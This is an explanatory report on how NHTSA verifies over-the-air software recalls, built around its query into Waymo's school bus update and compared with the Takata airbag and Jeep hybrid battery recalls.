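# Verifying over-the-air software recalls for driverless fleets: the Waymo school bus query and comparable cases

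## How US vehicle recalls work when the defect is in driving software

A US vehicle recall is a legal procedure in which a manufacturer reports a safety defect and corrects it free of charge. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, oversees it. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into a recall software update that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had sent to its driverless taxis a year earlier to stop them from passing stopped school buses. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and most of the violations known to NHTSA happened after Waymo had reported the update complete. This timing raises the question of whether the update failed and how anyone could establish that.

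### Driverless cars and their updates

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving in a driverless car within set conditions, with nobody in the car ready to take over. Recall law applies both to these systems and to driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot, which a human driver has to supervise throughout.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of questions to Waymo, NHTSA defined the system under inquiry to include software, hardware and data "on or off the vehicle". The off-vehicle part includes remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere responds to the car's queries but does not steer it. For example, a car waiting at a school bus might send a query about whether it may go. If the person answers wrongly, the mistake did not start in the car's code, and updating that code may not fix it. In its first question, NHTSA requested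 the criteria by which either the automated driving system (ADS) or remote assistance decides that a car may proceed despite a stopped bus.

Every ADS has an operational design domain, the roads, places, weather and times in which its developer intends it to operate. An operator can shrink this domain without changing the software. For example, after documenting 19 illegal passes, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating its cars while children were traveling to and from school.

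An over-the-air update is new software that the developer sends to a vehicle wirelessly, without a workshop visit. Developers often use a staged release, in which part of the fleet gets the software first and the rest gets it over the following days or weeks. Waymo released its school bus update this way between November 5 and 17, 2025.

### The law behind a recall

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles under the "Certification of compliance" section of the U.S. Code. NHTSA does not approve driving software before release, whereas United Nations and Chinese rules require some checks first. NHTSA does test for compliance with federal safety standards, but its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* describes a program in which staff buy vehicles and equipment already on sale to consumers. Dealers do not sell a robotaxi fleet's driving software, so the program does not cover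 it.

NHTSA therefore regulates driving software after its release, through the law on defects. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) explains that a defect relates to safety when it involves an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury if a crash happens. A defect can meet this definition even if nobody has been hurt. Waymo, for example, reported no collisions from the school bus defect when it filed its recall.

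Title 49 of the U.S. Code sets out the main recall duties. Section 30118, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, covers finding and announcing a defect, and section 30119 covers the contents of the notice. Section 30120 covers the remedy, which is the action a manufacturer takes to correct the defect. The statute gives the government's powers to the Secretary of Transportation, for whom NHTSA acts.

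| Provision | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| 30118(a) and (b) | NHTSA may decide that a defect exists. Before a final decision it must let the manufacturer and other interested parties argue their case. After one, it must order the manufacturer to notify owners and remedy the defect. |
| 30118(c) | A manufacturer that learns of a defect, and decides in good faith that it relates to safety, must notify NHTSA, owners, purchasers and dealers. |
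| 30119(a) | The notice must describe the defect, evaluate the risk and explain how and when owners can get the free remedy. |
| 30120(a) | The manufacturer must remedy the defect without charge. For a vehicle it may choose repair, replacement or refund. |
| 30120(c) | If a repair is not adequate within a reasonable time, the manufacturer must replace the vehicle or refund its price, less depreciation. Sixty days without an adequate repair counts as too long unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. |
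| 30120(e) | NHTSA may hold a hearing on whether the manufacturer has reasonably met its remedy duties. If it has not, NHTSA must order specified action. |

Congress wrote these rules for cars sold to customers and defects repaired with parts, so they fit a robotaxi fleet poorly. Replacement or refund under 30120(c) protects a customer, but Waymo owns all the affected vehicles and would be refunding itself. The same subsection lets NHTSA speed up a slow remedy program where more parts suppliers or repair shops would help, but a wireless update needs neither. That leaves 30120(e) as the provision that could effectively compel a fleet operator, since an order for "specified action" could in principle require a new update or restrict where the cars drive. Section 30120 also contains no numerical test of adequacy, so it leaves open whether a remedy that cuts illegal passes by, say, 90% is adequate.

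### Why a wireless update can be a recall

In a recall, the manufacturer must give notice and provide a remedy. Neither duty depends on where the repair happens, so a recall need not bring cars back to a workshop. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *NHTSA Asserts Broad Authority Over New Vehicle Technologies*, interpreted a 2016 draft bulletin as claiming broad enforcement power over software, including "after-market software updates". In the final bulletin, NHTSA (2016) told manufacturers that they have a continuing obligation to look for safety problems and reduce the risk, including in automated technology already on the road. The agency also took the view that a software defect exists once the root cause of the hazard is known (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, 2016).

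In 2021, Tesla updated Autopilot to better recognize parked emergency vehicles but did not file a recall, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). NHTSA told the company that a manufacturer must file a recall notice when it issues an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, raised the same issue in the school bus query. She asked Waymo whether it had developed a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it.

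Even when the problem seems already solved, a recall filing obliges the manufacturer to state publicly what was wrong, which vehicles had the fault and what it changed. Without the filing, an outsider would have nothing to test the update against, and NHTSA would have no recall to reopen if the fault returned.

A manufacturer must file a Part 573 report, named after the federal regulation that governs it, within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that the form is an awkward fit for software. Waymo entered "N/A" for the part number, and "No Dealers" and "No Owners" in the notification schedule. The production dates it gave, August 20 to November 5, 2025, are the release dates of the software that introduced the fault and the software that replaced it. When Waymo filed on December 10, all 3,067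 affected vehicles had been running the new software for more than three weeks, so the recall required no further installation and took no cars off the road.

### From first report to recall query

The Office of Defects Investigation receives more than 6,000 consumer complaints in an average month, along with manufacturers' reports, news stories and court filings. Its staff rank possible defects by severity and frequency. Severity depends partly on whether a typical driver or occupant would notice a warning sign, which is awkward to apply to a car with no driver and often no occupant. The office doesn't need a minimum number of complaints to open an investigation. The school bus inquiry began with a single media report of a Waymo car driving around a bus in Atlanta. Investigators reasoned in the opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that a fleet covering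 about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

A preliminary evaluation is NHTSA's first formal stage of inquiry into a possible defect, which the agency aims to finish within eight months. Investigators review the information they have and send the manufacturer an information request. The request has legal force because Section 30166 of the U.S. Code allows NHTSA to inspect records and premises, require reports and answers under oath, and summon witnesses. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo to provide video and the software version in each car at the time of each incident, and to report any relevant change it might make in the following 120 days. A manufacturer that doesn't answer promptly and fully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

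If the evidence is still unclear, the office moves to an engineering analysis, which it aims to finish in 18 months. It can use NHTSA's test center and outside laboratories, and ask rival manufacturers about comparable vehicles.

Most cases never reach a formal finding because the manufacturer files a recall during the inquiry. NHTSA records these as "influenced recalls". If a manufacturer holds out, the agency may send a recall request letter, such as the one in which NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla to recall cars over a failing media control unit. If the manufacturer still refuses, the agency can make a formal defect decision, issue an order under section 30118(b) and, if necessary, sue in federal court. It seldom has to go that far. In 2019 it oversaw 966 recalls and counted only 88 formal investigations. Some cases also skip stages, as when Waymo filed its school bus recall less than two months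 into the preliminary evaluation, without an engineering analysis.

After a recall begins, the manufacturer reports on its progress every quarter for eight quarters, then once a year for three years. A recall query is an NHTSA inquiry into a recall already made, and can examine, for example, whether the remedy was adequate or whether owners received proper notice. In its 2020 account of its process, NHTSA classes the query as an administrative investigation, which examines whether a company met its legal obligations, rather than a defect investigation. The manufacturer has already conceded that the defect exists. In the Waymo query, NHTSA will also look for the causes of incidents in vehicles that had already received the update. The target for completing the query is again eight months.

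A query can end in several ways:

- NHTSA closes it and publishes a closing document with its conclusions. It can return to the subject if new information appears.
- The manufacturer files a further recall, with a new remedy or a wider set of vehicles.
- NHTSA holds a hearing under section 30120(e) and orders specified action.
- The two sides agree a consent order, a settlement with binding terms. The carmaker FCA US entered one over its failure to remedy defective vehicles adequately within a reasonable time.

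Investigators may close an investigation without action because the remedy worked or because they did not find enough evidence to show that it had failed, so the closure alone is limited evidence that the remedy worked.

### Three questions about a remedy

Verifying a software recall means checking whether every car received the update, whether the update removed the cause that the manufacturer identified, and whether the unsafe behavior stopped.

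GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that NHTSA judges the effectiveness of recalls largely by completion rates, the share of defective vehicles that manufacturers have fixed. This measure makes sense for privately owned cars, whose owners may ignore a recall letter for years, and for defective parts, because a sound replacement usually removes the cause of the defect. For a robotaxi fleet, the completion rate is of very little use, because Waymo owns the cars, knows which software each one runs and could report 100 percent on the day it filed the recall. An investigator may want to check Waymo's records, but confirming installation is unlikely to be the hard part.

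According to Waymo, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on to get out of the way because its software determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The new software prioritizes staying stopped over clearing the path. Engineers can check a change like this by resimulation, which means running the new software on recorded sensor data from a past event to see what it would have done. A good result shows that the known fault no longer occurs in the replayed situations, but it cannot rule out a second fault that causes the same illegal pass.

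Only driving on public roads can show whether the behavior stopped. Investigators need to compare the number of violations with the exposure, meaning the number of chances for the behavior to occur. A growing fleet meets more school buses, so total violations can rise even as violations become less likely at each encounter. This is why NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

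Unlike a new airbag inflator, Waymo's software also keeps changing after a repair, and a later release can undo that repair. The original defect arose in a similar way. According to Waymo, the features that made its cars clear a path for buses had been in the software for some time without causing this problem, until the August 2025 release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do.

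## Checking a recall of physical parts: Takata airbags and Jeep hybrid batteries

A recall of physical parts should be easier to verify than a recall of driving software. Two US cases show how far this is true. In the Takata airbag recalls, carmakers replaced a dangerous part in tens of millions of vehicles, and much of the work was finding the owners. In the Jeep plug-in hybrid recalls, dealers installed software meant to detect faulty batteries, and some of the repaired vehicles caught fire.

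### From part number to completion rate

The Japanese supplier Takata made airbag inflators, metal canisters in which a propellant burns to fill the bag with gas. Years of heat and humidity can make the propellant burn so violently that the canister bursts and throws metal into the cabin, according to CollisionWeek. Claims Journal (2024) reported that NHTSA had confirmed 28 US deaths by September 2024. The recalls are the largest in US history and, by NHTSA's count, cover about 67 million airbags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers.

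Verifying that dealers replaced a part mostly means matching records. The manufacturer searches its production records for vehicles built with the suspect part number, then lists them by vehicle identification number, which is unique to each car. Owners and dealers can look up that number to see whether a recall is still open. After the repair, the dealer files a claim for payment. FCA US records completed repairs from the claims it pays, according to *High Voltage Battery* (2024), its dealer instructions for the first Jeep recall. A dealer who replaces a battery must also return the old one or lose a $2,500 deposit. An auditor therefore has two independent pieces of evidence that a battery was replaced, the paid claim and the returned part.

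The manufacturer compiles these records into quarterly reports, which give the recall's completion rate. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average of 65.8% for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022 that had at least five quarters of reports. Vehicles up to three years old reach about 87%, because their owners still visit franchised dealers. Older cars change hands, and the recall letter goes to the wrong address. One manufacturer found that around 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. Waymo did not have this problem because it owned its fleet.

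The Takata cars were often old, which made them hard to reach. By December 2019, more than 41 million vehicles were under recall for about 56 million inflators, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020). Axios (2020) reported that carmakers had repaired 36 million airbags by January 2020, with about 15.9 million still unrepaired. Eleven manufacturers had completed at least 70% of their repairs in the main priority groups, but only one had passed 90%.

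NHTSA later counted about 50 million inflators as "repaired or otherwise accounted for". The share "otherwise accounted for" could be large, because manufacturers classed up to 30% of the Takata vehicles as unreachable for reasons such as export, scrapping or theft. Nearly 5 million vehicles still needed the repair in 2026, according to the trade newsletter Dealership Guy. That was about 20% fewer than two years earlier, partly because old cars had gone out of use, which reduces the number of dangerous vehicles on the road without any repairs. In February 2026, NHTSA announced that FCA US was still telling owners of its unrepaired Takata vehicles not to drive them.

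These numbers come from the manufacturers, and NHTSA has not always checked them. Good Morning America reported that a government Inspector General found agency staff were not verifying completion rates. In the same review, the Inspector General examined 36 Takata recall reports and found that more than 40% of the initial versions lacked required information.

### Why a new inflator did not always end the danger

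A completion rate gives only the number of repairs, so engineers have to test the parts themselves to judge them. They can take inflators of different ages and from different climates out of scrapped or repaired cars, fire them in a closed rig, and see whether the canisters burst. Tests on inflators from roughly 300,000 Honda and Acura vehicles of model years 2001 to 2003 found especially high rupture rates, according to Automotive Fleet. A regulator can use results like these to tell manufacturers which cars to repair first, which it can't do from a completion rate because that counts every unrepaired car the same.

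Some early replacements were new Takata inflators that used the same propellant, ammonium nitrate. Installing them made practical sense because replacement parts were scarce and each inflator design fits only certain vehicles. The propellant also takes years to degrade, so a new inflator was at first much safer than an old one. But it would age in the same way, and carmakers later had to replace these inflators too.

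The repair records for the first replacement could accurately show that the dealer had fitted the right part number to the right car, and the manufacturer could properly count the car as complete. But the records could not show how the new inflator would behave after a decade in Florida. An ordinary bench test of a new inflator could not show this either, because the propellant had not yet degraded. Engineers would have to age the inflator artificially with heat and moisture, and assume that a few months in a chamber resemble ten years in a car.

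Evidence from the road can arrive years late. A Honda driver was killed in a crash in Alabama in 2018, but NHTSA did not confirm it as the 28th death until 2024, when the agency received new information from Honda.

### The Jeep hybrid batteries

The Jeep recalls are a useful halfway case because the defect was physical but the remedy was mostly software. In May 2023 FCA US, the Stellantis company that makes Jeeps, began investigating fires in the high-voltage batteries of its Wrangler plug-in hybrids. By November it knew of eight fires. All eight vehicles were parked and switched off, and six were connected to chargers, according to Stellantis' *Statement* (2023).

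FCA US recalled 32,125 Wranglers that month. It stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-787* (2023) that "the defect has not been identified". It had asked to buy back the burned vehicles and had taken apart the battery packs of the two it received. It used the supplier Samsung SDI's records to select the vehicles to recall, which were those with cells made between January 21 and October 2, 2021.

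The remedy became available in February 2024. Dealers loaded new software into the module that controls the battery pack, charged the battery to at least 90%, and ran a test lasting several hours. The test included two three-hour periods in which the vehicle "slept" while the software checked for signs of a failing cell. If the software set a fault code, the dealer replaced the battery. Otherwise, the vehicle kept its existing battery. FCA US told dealers to expect "very few" replacements.

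Between June and July 2024 FCA US received three reports of post-remedy battery fires, meaning fires in Wranglers that already had this software. Other fires occurred in vehicles outside the first recall. In September the company announced a second recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V720* (2025). It covered 118,230 Wranglers and 35,802 Grand Cherokees. The remedy was again revised software, followed by a new battery if needed.

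The third recall, announced on October 30, 2025, was similar but larger. FCA US knew of 19 more fires. Nine were in vehicles with the second remedy's software, and ten involved cells made outside the range covered by the second recall. In the amended version of its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V741* (2025), the company again called its remedy "ineffective at detecting certain abnormalities".

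| | First recall, 23V-787 | Second recall, 24V-720 | Third recall, 25V-741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | September 2024 | October 2025 |
| Vehicles | 32,125 | 154,032 | 320,068 |
| Estimated share with the defect | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Fires reported after the previous remedy | None possible | 3 | 9 |
| Injuries reported | 0 | 2 | 1 |

FCA US's software missed some dangerous batteries, and the company's list of suspect vehicles was also too short. Multiplying the number of vehicles in each recall by the estimated share with the defect gives about 320 faulty batteries in the first recall, 1,540 in the second and 16,000 in the third.

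Neither mistake showed up in the completion figures. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V720* (2026) shows that on October 24, 2025, FCA US submitted a quarterly count of 118,940 vehicles remedied under the second recall, or 77%. On the same day, the company's regulations committee decided that a safety defect potentially existed in all the vehicles of the third recall, which included those 118,940. The count of vehicles "remedied" under the second recall still rose by 3,462 in the following quarter. NHTSA counts a vehicle as remedied if a dealer has inspected it and found that it doesn't need a remedy, so the vehicle is added to the total even if the test result was wrong.

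The nine fires show that the second remedy missed some faulty batteries, but it may still have reduced the risk. In its filings, FCA US listed 13 field reports received between late February and early September 2024, before the second remedy, or roughly 1.3 per 100,000 recalled vehicles per month. From January to September 2025, as the number of repaired vehicles rose from about 16,000 to 119,000, the nine fires amounted to roughly 1.2 per 100,000 repaired vehicles per month. With so few fires, the two rates could be this similar by chance even if the remedy had halved the risk. The comparison is also inexact because the 13 earlier reports came from all markets, while the vehicle counts are for the US.

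The third remedy is again a software update, followed by a new battery if needed. FCA US added a warranty, with no time or mileage limit, that covers a new battery if a defect-related warning appears later. By the end of June 2026, it had remedied 216,477 vehicles, or 68%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V741* (2026). The report does not record fires in repaired vehicles, so it cannot show whether the remedy has worked. Levine's *Jeep Wrangler 4xe Battery Fire Class Action Lawsuit* (2026) reports that three lawsuits over the batteries were pending in October 2026. FCA US denies the allegations in the first lawsuit, and no court has ruled that the vehicles are defective.

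FCA US could have avoided the detection problem by replacing every battery. It did something close to this in a separate recall in November 2023, when it offered to buy back batteries supplied as parts (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-090*). For whole vehicles the cost would be much higher. If 5% of the batteries are faulty, replacing all of them would mean discarding some 304,000 good ones to remove 16,000 bad ones. In June 2026 the company recalled about 17,277 Chrysler Pacifica hybrids over battery fires, and its *High Voltage Battery* (2026) again tells dealers to install monitoring software and replace a battery only if necessary.

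### What a part offers the checker

A recall of physical parts is easier to check because investigators can keep the parts. A laboratory can store an inflator, X-ray it, cut it open and send others from the same batch to a second laboratory. Inflators fail under a few conditions, mainly heat, moisture and time, which engineers can reproduce on a bench. Once engineers understand the mechanism, they can also judge a proposed remedy before anyone drives with it. A replacement inflator without ammonium nitrate removes this particular cause of rupture, so a checker can confirm that the cause is gone by confirming the part number.

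Software is easier to test than batteries in one way, because every car running the same release has an identical copy of the code, while battery packs of the same design differ and perhaps one in twenty is faulty. Engineers can store that code and test it as often as they like. But whether a driverless car stops for a school bus also depends on the position of the bus, the other traffic, the light and sometimes the reply from remote assistance, and a test covers only the combinations that someone thought to include or happened to record.

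Physical evidence doesn't guarantee an explanation either. In August 2024, more than a year after the first Jeep investigation began, Samsung SDI named damage to the separator, the layer that keeps a cell's electrodes apart, as the most likely root cause. The damage led to a fire only in combination with "other complex interactions within the cell". In 2025 Samsung SDI took apart the battery from another burned vehicle and found the same defect in cells from outside the suspect range. The two companies were still looking for contributing factors after remedying more than 100,000 vehicles. Without fully understanding the mechanism, they could not easily create a representative set of faulty batteries to test the detection software on.

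Several of the difficulties in verifying a driving software update therefore also arise with physical parts. If a manufacturer misjudges the cause of a defect, its remedy will be incomplete however carefully dealers install it. Rare failures take a long time to show up in the statistics. Regulators depend on the manufacturer for most of the data.

A failed remedy is easier to notice in a recall of physical parts than in a software recall. A battery fire leaves a burned vehicle, and the owner has good reason to report it. When a driverless taxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, there is no damage to find, and people outside the company learn of it only if a witness or a camera was there.

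## The school bus defect and Waymo's November 2025 software update

On the afternoon of Monday, September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi drove around a school bus that had stopped in Atlanta to let children off. A woman recorded it on video, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta*.

NHTSA described the car's path in the document that opened its investigation. The car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then steered slightly right to avoid the bus's front corner, turned left across the front, and turned left again to drive the full length of the bus's left side. On the way, it passed the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus to keep children from walking too close to it, while students were getting off nearby. It then passed the extended stop arm, the folding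 stop sign on the left side of the bus.

Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign (O'Kane, 2025, *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*). This is plausible for the first few seconds, because a stop arm on the left of a bus is hard to see from the right. It is less convincing for the later part of the maneuver, when the car crossed in front of the bus, because school buses also have red lights at the front. Waymo did not immediately answer O'Kane's question about whether the car could see the children or the crossing arm.

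NHTSA had only this one event on file when it opened its preliminary evaluation on October 17, which covered an estimated 2,000 vehicles. When the agency announced the investigation three days later, Waymo said it had already sent software updates to its fleet to improve performance, O'Kane reported. The December recall filing doesn't mention those updates, and the only fix it describes is one Waymo approved on October 30. The earlier updates may have had little to do with school buses, or they may have been an unsuccessful first attempt to fix the defect.

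### How the defect worked

Waymo explained the cause in its Part 573 report of December 10, which NHTSA numbered 25E084. An existing feature and a new software release combined to produce the fault:

1. A car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicted what the other road users nearby intended to do. The release dated August 20, 2025 had changed the method for making these predictions.
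3. With the new method, the software sometimes concluded that the car was impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. An older feature, designed to stop Waymo's cars from holding up buses, then put clearing the way ahead of waiting.
5. The car drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm.

Waymo gave no example of a wrong prediction. Perhaps the software expected the bus to pull away and concluded that the waiting car was in the way. Philip Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a school bus does not move until the driver has closed the door and turned off the signals, so a waiting car has no reason to clear the way. He is right about buses, but this doesn't count against Waymo's account, in which the software wrongly concluded that the car was in the way.

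The remedy changed the fourth step so that waiting now comes first. Waymo did not say whether it also corrected the predictions. If not, a car might still wrongly calculate that it is blocking a bus, but it should now stay where it is.

This is a sensible repair because it protects against many kinds of wrong predictions. But as Waymo describes it, the rule applies to a bus "with its red lights flashing and/or the stop arm extended", so the car must first recognize those signals. If the Atlanta car could not see the lights or the sign, this change alone would not have made it stop.

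### From the first known event to the recall

In the table below, most of the dates for events inside Waymo come from its filing, and information on events outside the company comes from NHTSA, the Austin school district and press reports.

| Date in 2025 | Inside Waymo | Outside Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| August 19–20 | Date of the faulty release (August 20) | School year begins in Austin (August 19) |
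| Mid-September | Faulty release reaches most of the fleet | |
| September 22 | First event that Waymo later linked to the defect | Atlanta event |
| September 25 | | First of 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect |
| October | Engineers study a rise in illegal passes, find the cause and write a fix | NHTSA opens its evaluation (October 17); Austin complains of 12 violations (October 29) |
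| October 30 | Field Safety Committee approves the fix | |
| November 5 | Staged release begins; Waymo writes to Austin about updates | |
| November 14 | | Last of the 12 linked citations; last of Austin's first 19 violations |
| November 17 | Staged release ends | |
| November 20–24 | Waymo tells reporters the updates have improved performance | Austin demands a pause; NHTSA asks about a fix and a recall |
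| December 2 | Safety Board decides on a recall | |
| December 3 | | NHTSA sends its information request |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall | |

The first event in Waymo's chronology happened on the same day as the Atlanta event but may not be the same one. Waymo wrote that a car in an unnamed city slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded, that the company's own field monitoring identified the event, and that no citation followed. In NHTSA's account, the Atlanta car stopped, and the agency learned of the event from the media. If these were two events, the Atlanta one, which started the federal investigation, might not be an example of the defect that Waymo recalled. Waymo's explanation that the Atlanta car could not see the signals also suggests a different cause.

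The Field Safety Committee approved the fix as a hotfix, an urgent change sent outside the normal release schedule, 38 days after the first known event. It also began analyzing how much risk the behavior posed. The Safety Board decided on a recall 33 days later, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo knew of no collisions and argued in the filing that the cars' sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional as the cars passed the buses.

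The December recall added no new software, so the remedy in the filing for the 3,067 vehicles is the November update. According to the filing, the update and the recall were one attempt at a fix, so any later violation is evidence against one remedy rather than two. Koopman counts them as two failed attempts, and the Austin district also listed them separately in a January statement.

### Austin's cameras and the district's letter

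The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras record vehicles that pass while the stop arm is out, and the registered owner receives the citation by mail. Waymo is the registered owner of its cars, so it was receiving evidence of the violations directly.

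The district was slower to notice. Its police department had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and the few that went to Waymo did not stand out. Bus drivers had not reported the cars either. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, said staff discovered the nature of the violations when they reviewed the bus videos. The Atlanta event had prompted the review.

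On October 29 the district wrote to Waymo about 12 violations, asking it to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem. Waymo's committee approved the hotfix the next day. The filing does not mention the letter, and the engineers had already written the change in October, so the letter can at most have sped up a decision that was close. On November 5 Waymo replied that it had made "certain software updates" to improve how its cars behaved around school buses.

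Austin ISD's lawyers wrote again on November 20, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They now counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's November 5 letter. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The car then continued through a crosswalk and an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped.

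This appears to be the event that NewsNation places on South First Street on November 14. The car stopped for the student, then accelerated before the student had finished crossing. Waymo responded to the Austin videos by saying that its cars "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle". That could be literally true if the student had already left the car's lane, but Texas law requires a driver to wait until the bus moves again or turns off its signals.

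The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". They demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had made more thorough changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. They asked for an answer the same day.

### Five violations during a staged release

The dates do not support the first half of the lawyers' conclusion. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 violations between August 19 and November 14, so the five that followed Waymo's letter must have happened between November 5 and November 14, while Waymo was still updating the fleet. Some or all of the five cars may have been running the old software.

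The filing gives only the first and last dates of the update. If Waymo had updated the same number of cars each day, about three quarters of the fleet would have had the new software by November 14. But staged releases usually start slowly, so the true share could have been much lower.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, the last of them on November 14. If the car cited that day was already running the new software, the update had not fixed the defect. Waymo did not state which version the car was running, one of the details NHTSA requested in December.

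The same uncertainty applies to a violation in Atlanta on November 11, reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Across the two cities, at least six recorded violations occurred during the staged release.

All five Austin violations in November happened before Waymo's November 17 update, but some press coverage made them look like failures of the finished update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* gave the date of the update and then reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made its changes, so a reader would naturally assume they happened after November 17.

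Waymo contributed to the confusion by writing to the district about its updates on the first day of a release that took 12 more days to finish. The delay in finding violations also contributed. The district learned of three violations only after an email exchange with Waymo on November 18, four days after the last of them happened. A regulator that used report dates would wrongly count these three as happening after the remedy.

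The district soon had better evidence, because it recorded another violation on December 1, two weeks after the release had ended.

### The refusal to pause

Waymo declined a request to stop operating during school hours. "They disagreed with our risk assessment," Pickford told FOX 7 Austin. The company said the updates had "meaningfully improved performance". When it announced the recall on December 5, it said its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers.

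A pause would have kept children safe from this defect whether or not the update worked. It would also have taken the cars off the road citywide for about eight hours a day, including the morning and evening rush. Koopman argues that Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its operational design domain until it had proved a fix. He suggests narrower ways to do this than a pause, such as keeping the cars away from scheduled bus stops at the published times or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading children.

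Another disadvantage of a complete pause is that cars that never meet a school bus produce no evidence of whether the update works. Koopman also suggests putting human safety drivers in cars that operate near school buses, which would have let Waymo keep collecting data on encounters with someone in the car ready to brake.

On November 24, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had paused or planned to pause, and also asked about a fix and a recall. The fix had already been in every car for a week. Her wording suggests that Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, did not know this for certain five weeks into a formal investigation. Unlike a carmaker that sends parts to dealers, Waymo could change its whole fleet without outsiders noticing.

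Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days after the email. The filing does not mention the email or the district's demand, so the timing alone cannot show how much outside pressure influenced the decision.

### Violations that the stated cause does not explain

According to Waymo, this behavior "only manifested" with the August 20 release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. But Austin's record of violations starts in the first week of school, about a month before most of the fleet had the release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that Atlanta's school district had reported six violations since May, and a violation in May could not have involved software released in August.

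The two districts had together recorded 25 violations by mid-November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, so at least 13 of the 25 are not on its list. Waymo must either have attributed some of these to other causes or not yet have known what caused them when it filed, though it had received copies of the Austin violations three weeks earlier and Atlanta police had sent it six notices, each with a $1,000 fine.

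The filing suggests that the problem was older. Waymo's engineers found the defect while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the stop arm out, so some passes had presumably happened before the increase. Waymo didn't state how common these earlier passes were or what caused them.

The videos also differ in ways that a single cause does not easily explain. The recalled defect involves a car that was "stopped or stopping" and then proceeded. Some of the Austin videos that NewsNation describes fit that description, showing the car stop and then drive around the bus a few seconds later. In others, the car drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms and halted abruptly beside the bus, or did not stop at all. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop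 first.

Koopman's evidence supports the conclusion that the cars were probably passing school buses illegally for reasons beyond the one the recall described, such as failing to recognize the signals in time. His claim that Waymo's explanation "simply does not match up with the videos" goes too far as a verdict on the whole recall, because Waymo attributed only 12 citations to this defect and the mismatched videos may come from the other citations.

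NHTSA's investigation was broader than the recall. Its December 3 letter defined the behavior it was investigating as passing a school bus at any time while the stop arm is extended, or while the bus is preparing to load, loading or finishing loading. This covers every illegal pass, whatever its cause in the software. Waymo could therefore fix the defect described in its recall and still have cars that illegally passed school buses.

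### What Waymo left out of the filing

Waymo wrote that it released the hotfix "following successful validation". It did not describe the tests, their results or the criteria for passing. The omission is not unusual, since the Part 573 form has no field for this information, but outsiders can check very little without it.

The word "successful" could describe different standards. Waymo might have replayed the recorded violations and confirmed that the car now stayed still in all of them. It might have run thousands of simulated encounters and accepted a small share of failures. It might only have confirmed that the cars did better than before or than human drivers. A later violation would contradict a claim that the software always waits, but not a claim that it usually does.

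The first installations began six days after the committee's decision. The engineers had written the change during October and may have started testing it then, so the validation was not necessarily rushed. In early December, after every car had the update, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. The fact that the fix was software would not have prevented Waymo from holding a similar session before the release.

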